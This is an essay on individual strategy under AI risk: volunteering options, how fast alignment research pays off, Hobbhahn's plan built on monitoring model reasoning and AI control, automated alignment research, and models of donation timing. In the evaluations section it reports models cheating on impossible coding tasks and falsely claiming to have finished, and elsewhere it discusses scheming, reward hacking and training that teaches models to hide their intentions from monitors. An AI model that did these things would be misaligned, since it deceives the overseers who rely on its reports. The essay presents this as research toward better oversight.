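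Training can backfire if alumni go on to make AI more capable. In 2024 MATS listed only three alumni who were doing so. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Someone who thinks that all work at leading AI companies brings the danger closer would think training had backfired for many more alumni.

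### A nurse with three hours a week and $1,000 a year

A hypothetical nurse in Ohio has $1,000 a year to give and three spare hours a week, which add up to 156 hours a year, or about four full-time weeks. She doesn't work at an AI company, so she can't speak out from inside one. Leading a PauseAI US group would take at least five hours a week, so she would have to share the job. A 12-week fellowship would mean leaving her hospital job, and most such programs look for research experience she doesn't have.

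She can still do everything else in the table. According to Longterm Wiki, each BlueDot course is free and requires 25 to 30 hours, which would take her nine or ten weeks. Two protests or other day-long events would take another 16 hours. She might spend 10 hours on letters to her representatives and a meeting with one of their staff. That leaves about 100 hours for a local group, if there is one nearby and it has more useful work for her than handing out flyers. An online team might be easier to fit around her shifts.

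She could talk to colleagues during breaks, though not to patients, who can't easily walk away. PauseAI also suggests that people ask their employers to take a position on AI risk. A hospital might well ignore her, but its director is more likely to know a state legislator than she is.

What the $1,000 achieves depends on what she knows. If someone she trusts is running a small project that needs $5,000, she can pay for a fifth of it. Otherwise, giving to a fund is probably better. She could also donate to a political candidate who takes AI risk seriously, if one is running and she is a citizen or permanent resident. Or she could keep the money to cover unpaid leave while she applies for jobs.

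A nurse's own profession may offer her the best chance of a new career. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd includes preparation for engineered pandemics among his eleven priorities, because AI could help people design dangerous viruses. He recommends stockpiling better protective equipment for essential workers, and BlueDot chose such stockpiles as the first focus of its scheme for starting new organisations. A nurse who has worn a respirator through a twelve-hour shift knows things about this equipment that a software engineer doesn't. With a few emails, she could begin to find out whether anyone would pay her for that knowledge.

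## Is alignment research slow to pay off?

How long alignment research takes to pay off depends partly on who does it. Before someone's work can make an AI system safer, they have to learn how to do research, the research has to produce a result, and a developer has to use it. The nurse in Ohio faces all three delays and, like most people who ask what they can do, can't start doing alignment research within weeks. The time needed for training doesn't mean the research itself is slow. Someone on a developer's safety team has already finished the training and can take a result straight to the colleagues who build the model.

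Suppose, for illustration, that training takes two years, a result takes a month and adoption takes six months. A nurse who retrained as a safety researcher would make a system safer after two years and seven months, while someone already trained would do so after seven months. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same research is a long-term strategy.

### Training, results and adoption

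Training usually takes the longest. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarises 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees said three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or only does well under close supervision. Employers want independent researchers because they have too few senior staff to supervise anyone else. A trainee with the technical skills may therefore still have to wait for a mentor.

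Results can come much faster. An April 2026 experiment on supervising advanced AI took less than two weeks. Researchers had a weak AI model train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The strong model scored 0 if it ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

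This work stalled at adoption. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple score, so another method might have worked. But MATS Research describes a more general obstacle, which is that research and production are separate jobs at the leading AI companies. Production engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody outside these companies can study that work. Outside researchers therefore depend on engineers they may never meet to adopt their methods.

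### Which kinds of research are quick?

Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, can be useful within weeks because nobody has to change the model first. For example, Petri, a tool that simulates conversations to provoke bad behaviour, came out in 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic was using it to compare the released Claude Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the same model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two other tests that developers ran on their own models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A developer can read such figures and release the model anyway, so evaluations reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results.

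Fixing failures that researchers have already observed can also be quick. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) released an AI agent that retrains models, with very little human help, to reduce problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Findings from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, take longer to turn into fixes, but not decades. In 2024 researchers found that a single pattern in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Two years later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that AI agents had edited this pattern to help a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

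Theoretical work on superhuman systems is much slower. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center described the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Chen and colleagues still list this among hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI to do work that people can't reliably judge.

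The delays in this table are rough guesses for people who already have the training.

| Research | What a developer gets | Delay before it affects a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Measurements of a particular model | Weeks to months |
| Fixes for observed failures | New training data or a training method | Months, if the fix works on large models |
| Interpretability | Monitors for suspicious activity, or edits to the model | Months for a simple monitor, years for a full explanation of the model's reasoning |
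| Theory of superhuman systems | A way to supervise AI that people can't check | Many years, and perhaps never |

The evidence is stronger for quick results than for quick adoption. The April method failed on a production model, and most of the August fixes were for small models that anyone can download.

### Hobbhahn's plan

If time is short, researchers can choose work that will be ready soon enough. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research tried to do this in *What's the short timeline plan?* He imagined a company that expected to build an AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed there would be no scientific breakthroughs or major treaties before then, so the plan had to rely on better versions of existing tools.

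He set two minimum goals. The company must prevent the theft of its models, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals without anyone detecting or stopping it. If the company could trust that AI, it could use it to work out how to align the next one.

Most of Hobbhahn's top priorities follow from those goals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he wanted companies to keep this reasoning readable and honest, even if it doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes uses five times as expensive. Other programs could then monitor it for signs of scheming. If the reasoning stopped being readable, companies would have to rely on control, which means assuming that the model is scheming and designing safeguards that work anyway. He also wanted better evaluations, better security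 and more research on how scheming develops. He ranked basic research on interpretability and on supervising superhuman AI lower because he thought it was too risky with two or three years left.

A commenter called Akash objected that Hobbhahn's plan left out governments. A different plan for the same few years could include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials and preparations for an emergency. Hobbhahn said he would love to see somebody write it. He admitted that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might not make sacrifices for readable reasoning either, so without some government pressure, research could be ready in time and still go unused.

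Another commenter thought the plan said too little about alignment itself. Control can eventually fail, and a company that discovered its model was scheming might carry on because a rival was close behind. A third pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1 only nine weeks after o1 came out. Hobbhahn hoped that AI would compress 100 years of safety research into less than a year. At that rate, nine weeks would produce at least 17 years' worth of research, but a company that solved alignment in that time would still have to get its rivals to use the solution.

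Others found Hobbhahn too gloomy. He had written that leaving out any top priority would very likely be catastrophic. One reader replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed that his wording was too strong and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept. This weaker claim makes the plan easier to defend and more useful to a researcher who can complete only one part of it.

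### What the automated researchers did

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of this research itself. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce in other models. Four concern honesty:

- sycophancy, here giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees
- deception, or stating a known falsehood under pressure
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support
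- concealing uncertainty

Three are about resisting misuse: jailbreaks, privacy violations and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The others are social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting the literal wording of a goal instead of doing what the user wants.

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method scored nothing if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

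The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}.$$

If a model passes 40% of the tests before training and 85% afterwards, it has gained 45 of the 60 percentage points it was missing, or 75%. According to Anthropic, this share ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The best methods also helped on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

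Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

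Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas and the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 people each toss a coin ten times, there's about an 80% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more heads by luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than their volunteers.

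The size of the AI's lead also depends on which humans you compare it with. In its summary, Anthropic reports 85% for the AI on deception and an average of 20% for six researchers. But it also reports that the AI did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. The best human proposal is the relevant comparison for a company choosing a method.

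In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is the study's best evidence that adoption could be quick, because the model was close to a real product. However, the score covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 targeted, and it came from the same kind of audit Sonnet 5 was optimising for. Anthropic's normal training also has to address many other problems.

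### Is it still worth training people?

These results make some training less valuable. A person who starts a five-year doctorate now to run experiments like these will probably finish long after AI can do them more cheaply. The people MATS Research interviewed already expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. David Demitri Africa forecasts that, if AI improves at a moderate pace, researchers could hand open-ended experiments, but not whole research projects, over to it completely by mid-2027.

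It's less clear that AI can take over the rest of the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hardest part is judging whether all the evidence, taken together, shows that a new system is safe. Suppose that ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

$$0.1^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

If all ten share a blind spot, the chance is still 10%. Copies of one model working as researchers may well share blind spots, and training that rewards them for convincing people could leave mainly the mistakes that people don't notice.

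*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that other fields have a similar problem. Nobody can train an AI medical researcher by waiting to see whether each idea cures Alzheimer's, because that would take far too long. This is a good reply to the claim that safety research is uniquely hard to automate. But a trial with a few hundred patients can show that a drug doesn't work, whereas the first clear sign that a powerful AI only seemed safe might be a catastrophe.

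Research done before AI speeds up could become more valuable, because AI can build on it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, though this was tried only once. An unfinished idea from 2026 might also be useful if an AI can finish it in 2028. But agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same literature, so the test shows that an extra suggestion added little, not that human research is useless.

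Todd wants much more alignment research before AI accelerates, because the systems of that time will help build and align their successors. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has a similar intermediate goal. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he hopes to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as people are, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning AI smarter than us.

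A newcomer probably shouldn't spend years learning to run experiments that AI can already run. Designing tests and judging evidence look like better skills to learn, although good judgement takes longer to develop and depends on the same scarce mentors. Todd thinks engineering and operations are quickly becoming the bottleneck, so people who are already engineers or managers may be able to help sooner.

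### Safer in which sense?

A fast result is valuable only if it addresses the right safety problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment". It can mean that a system reliably does what its developers want, that it doesn't make society worse, or that it won't pursue goals that lead it to take control from people.

Progress on one problem can set back progress on another. A model that hallucinates less is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But if it's also secretly working against its developers, a more accurate picture of the world may help it deceive them. Jha and colleagues make a similar point about training a model not to write down objectionable thoughts. The reasoning looks better, but the model may only have learned to hide its intentions, which would defeat the monitoring in Hobbhahn's plan.

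Hallucination is one of the ten failures in the August study, so a high score in that study doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of takeover. Developers still have reason to reduce hallucinations, since an unreliable model is also a poor assistant for safety research. But researchers who want to reduce existential risk should check whether a fix also makes scheming easier or harder to detect. When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model better at recognising tests. This helps, but it can't catch side effects that nobody measures.

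### Action now, research later?

The contrast between quick individual action and slow alignment research holds best for people with no technical training who expect the danger within a few years. A schoolteacher can write to a senator this week but may not be ready to do useful research before 2029. The contrast mostly disappears for people who already have research skills. A researcher can start building a test for deception this week and might influence a model's release within months, while the teacher's letter may support a law that takes a year or more to pass.

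If a superhuman system arrives in 2028 and nobody knows how to supervise it, quick fixes for sycophancy won't be enough. Researchers working on the theory of such systems would need more time. They might get it if a government or company agrees to wait, but not by working faster on sycophancy.

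## Does theory favour effort now or later?

A donor can give $1,000 away this year, or invest it and give more later. A graduate can start on safety research, or first spend some years recruiting others to do it. Researchers have written about such choices since at least 2014, and they agree that some kinds of work should come early. Their advice about money varies much more, from spending nothing for decades to spending a third of a fund every year. It varies mostly because they make different assumptions about when dangerous AI will arrive and whether money will be worth anything afterwards.

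### Which work should come first?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find out that the danger lay elsewhere, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who started later would know better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

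He also gave four reasons for starting early:

| Reason | Why early effort is worth more | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | The community spends less time going the wrong way | Finding out which risk is largest |
| Self-improvement | A lasting skill pays off over more years | Getting a degree |
| Growth | Money and supporters multiply | Recruiting people who recruit others |
| Serial depth | Some steps have to wait for earlier ones | Research in which each result builds on the last |

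Growth makes the biggest difference over long periods. If a movement keeps growing by 20% a year, one extra member today becomes about 95 in 25 years ($1.2^{25}$). That is close to Ord's guess that an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. After four years, though, one extra member has become only about two. Investments grow even more slowly. At 3% a year after inflation, money gains 13% in four years and takes 23 years to double. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

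He was least sure about serial depth. Two hundred students can't write one doctoral thesis in a week, so some research has to start well before anyone needs it. But the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He therefore recommended spending a decade on recruiting, training and working out priorities before doing most of the research on specific risks. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

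The newcomer on LessWrong also ranked public and political work above technical research, but did so in the belief that only several years were left. Ord valued political influence and supporters because they stay useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and he thought there were 25 to 35 years left to use them. On the newcomer's schedule, Ord's argument would favour specialist technical work, which he expected to become the best use of a career as the danger came closer. The kind of political work also matters, because getting to know a legislator builds general influence, while a letter about one bill is direct work that loses most of its value after the vote.

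In 2026 a forum curator reposted the essay and asked whether the community had spent the intervening years well. One reader thought the community had repeatedly pulled people and money out of projects that were growing well. That's one person's impression, but it suggests that people didn't follow Ord's advice very closely.

### Preparing for the scenario with the least time

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, found a reason to do more direct work now. Many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028. If work on a problem has diminishing returns, today's workers can make more difference to the early scenario because fewer people will have contributed to it.

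He called AI "soon" if it arrived within 20 years and "later" if it arrived in the 50 years after that. He then compared the value $v$ of a little extra work on each scenario:

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the scenario, and $n$ is how well work done today will fit the problem when it comes, which allows for nearsightedness. The total effort that everyone will have put in by then is $r$. We divide by $r$ because an extra worker adds less when the total effort is larger.

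This treatment of crowding assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. That is a reasonable guess when nobody knows whether a problem will take ten years of work or ten thousand. Going from 10 to 20 years of work has about the same chance of solving it as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes a hundredth of the extra work.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Going by their median answers, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. But work done now would suit the early scenario 1.5 times as well, and the later scenario would eventually get ten times the effort. Since $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$, extra work on the early scenario was, by this estimate, about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

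That result assumes that work done today doesn't attract any further work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that it does, with effort on both scenarios growing exponentially, so someone who adds 1% to all the work done so far also adds 1% to the eventual total. The comparison then depends on how much work each scenario has already had. His colleagues' median answer was that the later scenario had received three times as much, which gives $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$ and makes later-focused work about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to be between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field might be neglecting the early scenario.

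The estimates varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest answer to each question makes work on the later scenario eight times as valuable as work on the early one, while using the highest answers makes work on the early scenario about 150 times as valuable as work on the later one.

His "soon" period ends in 2035, and the 0.22 now looks far too low. If AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following 50 years, the early scenario comes out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other ratios have presumably changed since 2015 too, so I would not rely on those exact numbers.

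### Splitting a budget

Suppose the AI safety community has $100 million to divide between two scenarios. There is a 25% chance that AI arrives within five years and a 75% chance that it arrives later. Returns are logarithmic, and the scenarios differ only in probability. If $x$ million goes to the early scenario, the community wants to maximise

$$0.25 \ln x + 0.75 \ln(100 - x).$$

The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good on both sides:

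$$\frac{0.25}{x} = \frac{0.75}{100 - x}, \quad \text{so } x = 25.$$

The money is divided in proportion to the probabilities, with $25 million for the early scenario and $75 million for the later one. Spending everything on the likelier scenario would be a mistake, because the first few dollars spent on the other one are so valuable.

Now change one assumption. Governments and new donors will eventually put another $200 million into the later scenario, but their money will come too late to help with the early one. The condition becomes

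$$\frac{0.25}{x} = \frac{0.75}{300 - x}, \quad \text{so } x = 75.$$

The community should now spend $75 million on a scenario that is still only 25% likely. If the newcomers were going to bring $300 million, the community should spend all $100 million on that scenario.

The result depends just as much on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If returns follow a square root instead, so that they diminish more slowly, and no outside money is coming, the early scenario gets only $10 million.

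These splits are for the community as a whole, so someone with $1,000 should normally give all of it to whichever scenario has less than its share. If the community in the original example were spending $40 million on the early scenario and $60 million on the later one, an extra dollar would do twice as much good on the later one.

### How fast should donors spend?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled the choice between spending and saving. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They imagined a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research, spends some on influence over AI developers and policy, and invests the rest. The money $M$ therefore changes at the rate

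$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I,$$

where $r$ is the rate of return and $x_R$ and $x_I$ are the amounts going to research and influence.

Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also fades, losing half its value in about 2.8 years, and it gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end.

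The funder picks the spending schedule that maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

In this formula, $p(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate $d$, set at 2% a year, accounts for other disasters that would make the work useless. The table gives the approximate share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

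| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The community was then spending at most 3% a year. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close but slower spending if it is far off. The likely reason is that when early money barely changes the odds, a funder with decades to spare can save until there is enough to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

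Getting the spending rate wrong matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises $U$ by 39% if AGI is due around 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% if AGI is due around 2050 and safety is hard.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted that he had thought about some of them for only about five minutes. In November 2022 he ran it again with ranges instead of single values. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. He used few samples, so these figures are rough too. They still exceed what the community was spending, but a 35% rate makes sense only for a funder who is confident that AGI is near and safety is hard.

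One danger of saving is that the money can be lost before it is spent. The original estimate of the community's total wealth was $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after the paper came out. The main version of the model assumes that money grows smoothly, initially at 20% a year, though the November version allows investments to fall.

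The model also leaves out any way for the funder's spending to delay AGI, a more serious omission for anyone comparing research with politics. Cook and Corlouer expected any such delay to be too small to change the results much, especially if AGI was close. MIRI, which now campaigns for an international halt, would reject that assumption, and a model without such delays can't settle the disagreement.

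### What is money worth after AGI?

Michael Dickens got much lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If there hasn't been enough research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If there has, the funder gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money left over.

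If the median arrival date for AGI is ten years away, the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. If the median is 2050, the rate peaks at about 3%. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year. Dickens found no case in which the best rate went above 5%.

The gap between the two models probably exists mainly because Dickens's model values money left over after AGI and Cook and Corlouer's does not. Cook and Corlouer's funder therefore has only one reason to save, which is to pay for safety work later. An early draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and its funder spent a much larger share each decade and under some conditions spent everything at once. Dickens added the value because he thought the draft had made the question trivial, since a funder whose money is good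 for only one thing should obviously spend a lot on it.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Let the chance of survival be the square root of the share of the fund spent, so that spending a quarter gives a 50% chance and spending everything gives 100%. A funder who cares only about survival spends it all. A funder who wants the most money left over on average maximises

$$\sqrt{f}\,(1-f),$$

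where $f$ is the share spent. The answer is one third, which leaves a 42% chance that everyone dies. That's a terrible bargain for everyone except possibly the fund's accountant. Dickens's logarithm penalises spending less than this until the money has nearly run out, but it has the same odd feature: humanity's survival is worth more if the funder is rich. It would make more sense to give survival a large fixed value and add something for the leftover money.

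He had a point about other uses, though, because a donor who could also pay for malaria nets has to weigh the two causes. Dickens conceded that AGI might transform the economy so much that old savings become irrelevant, which would remove the reason for holding money back.

The models differ in other ways, such as how fast money grows, so leftover money may not explain the whole gap. The practical recommendations are also closer together than the headline figures. Cook's rates of 4–6% under uncertainty are close to Dickens's 3–5%, and Dickens thought it more likely than not that funders concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly.

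None of this applies directly to volunteers, because they can't save their time for later. The nurse in Ohio can only choose between using her evenings for direct work and using them to bring in more people or money. When a reader asked about this, Dickens tried treating recruitment as an investment that returns 20% a year, with a median AGI date of 2050 and 1% of the necessary workforce in place. In that model, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled it properly, and a community that followed the plan would have no research ready if AGI came in 2030.

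### Where does effort count most?

Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular scenario comes about. People often argue that effort has more leverage if AI arrives soon, since fewer others will have time to help. Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this in a research note they described as rough. They pointed out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives goes on to do well, and that how well it does may also depend on when AI arrives.

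Each of them estimated the value of the future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is the best future people could achieve. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe such as a war or pandemic ruins things, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't go wrong when working out what to aim for. One writer's figures were

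$$\text{AI in 2027: } 0.76 \times 0.97 \times 0.57 \times 0.50 \approx 0.21$$

$$\text{AI in 2035: } 0.80 \times 0.96 \times 0.65 \times 0.55 \approx 0.27$$

which makes the future worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035. The other writer's totals were 0.044 and 0.068, a ratio of 1.54. A later date gives institutions more time to prepare and probably means that AI improves less abruptly once it starts automating its own development. Waiting until 2045 looked worse than 2035 to both of them, largely because they expected authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

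The writers' ratios are similar, but their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of four or five, and one of them called many of the inputs guesses. The ratios are useful mainly as a threshold. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario.

The writers thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably clear that threshold. If AI comes soon, these people will make up a large share of everyone working on the problem, and many of them already know staff at the companies likely to build it. Large funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035 there would be more projects to fund, and perhaps AI workers that funders could hire by the thousand.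 So the writers advised funders to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. For work on improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, they tentatively suggested 2045.

The advice to funders is not a reason for small donors to wait, because they don't have to find ways to spend billions.

Leverage also has to be multiplied by the probability of each scenario. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as many percentage points in that scenario as in the 2035 one.

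### What current forecasts imply

Forecasters disagree about those probabilities. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later update, the group shortened its timelines slightly again and was somewhat more confident in them.

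In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with prediction markets and models of computing power, which mostly point to the 2030s. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 estimate also isn't very stable, as it was 13 years earlier than the estimate from a similar survey the year before.

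Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that nobody should pick a side. Even Kokotajlo's forecast is wide. His median for AI that matches top human experts at almost every intellectual task is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it comes after about 2050. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

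The table shows how much depends on the forecast. The spending rates are rough readings from the two models, matched by the number of years left and assuming medium difficulty where that matters. The last column is for a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as writing a book.

| Median date | Yearly spending if only survival counts | Yearly spending if leftover money counts too | Chance that a five-year project pays off in time |
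|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% or more | 5% or more | About half at best |
| 2038 | 12–30% | 3–5% | About 80% |
| 2047 | 10–12% | 3–5% | Probably over 80% |

Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, but he forecasts only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If a quicker project has 60% of the book's full value, Ord should write the book, while Kokotajlo, who expects transformative AI sooner, should choose the quicker project. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for timelines.

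He thinks the wider world does too little to prepare for early AI, while the AI safety community may be betting on it too heavily. A commenter disagreed about the community, and put the chance of AI fully automating AI research within five years at 50%. They added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on long ones, while the reverse is less often true. This seems right for much technical work, since a test for deception built for 2028 may still help in 2038, while a doctorate due to finish in 2031 would be of little use in 2028.

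It's less true of public warnings. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without a disaster, even though *AI 2027* was never meant as a precise prediction. Anyone writing to a senator can avoid this by saying the danger could come within a few years, without giving a date.

### Is it worth refining the forecast?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted in 2022 that better forecasts would help much. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he argued that most of what needs doing is the same on any reasonable timeline. He said companies should assess their models' risks more rigorously, governments should start regulating, and competent people should go to work for both. He accepted that plans for AGI in one year and in a hundred would differ, but thought such extremes were rare in practice.

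He also drew on his experience between 2020 and 2022, when he and his colleagues correctly expected great improvements in AI that produces text and images. This foresight didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. He thought forecasting had already made its most valuable contribution by showing that AGI this century was worth taking seriously. He also thought that people who remained unconvinced by 2022 were unlikely to change their minds because of one more survey.

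Commenters replied that two kinds of decision do depend on timelines. One is large spending. For a project that would help only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles what the project is worth, and some projects could cost billions. Brundage agreed that he should have mentioned this exception. The other is the choice of research. A safety researcher with five years left would scale up the best existing methods, one with ten would look for new ideas, and one with twenty would put more into building the field. The researcher who gave this example guessed that better timeline estimates would help 25–50% of people in AI safety research. The difference between 5 and 10 years mattered a great deal to that researcher's own plans, but the difference between 20 and 25 mattered much less.

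Brundage's argument holds up well for most actions open to people outside the field. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. A schoolteacher can decide whether to spend an afternoon writing a letter without knowing whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2047. She would need to know that to decide whether to resign and start a five-year doctorate, and forecasts are not yet precise enough to make that decision easy.

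## How is the expected value of an action compared with that of research?

To compare whether $1,000 would do more good in a research group or a political campaign, people estimate how much each would reduce existential risk and what that reduction costs. A donor can't make this comparison from a forecast of when AI will arrive alone.

### The calculation

The value of an action is the chance that it changes some event, times the risk removed if it does, minus the same product for harm:

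$$V = pR - qH.$$

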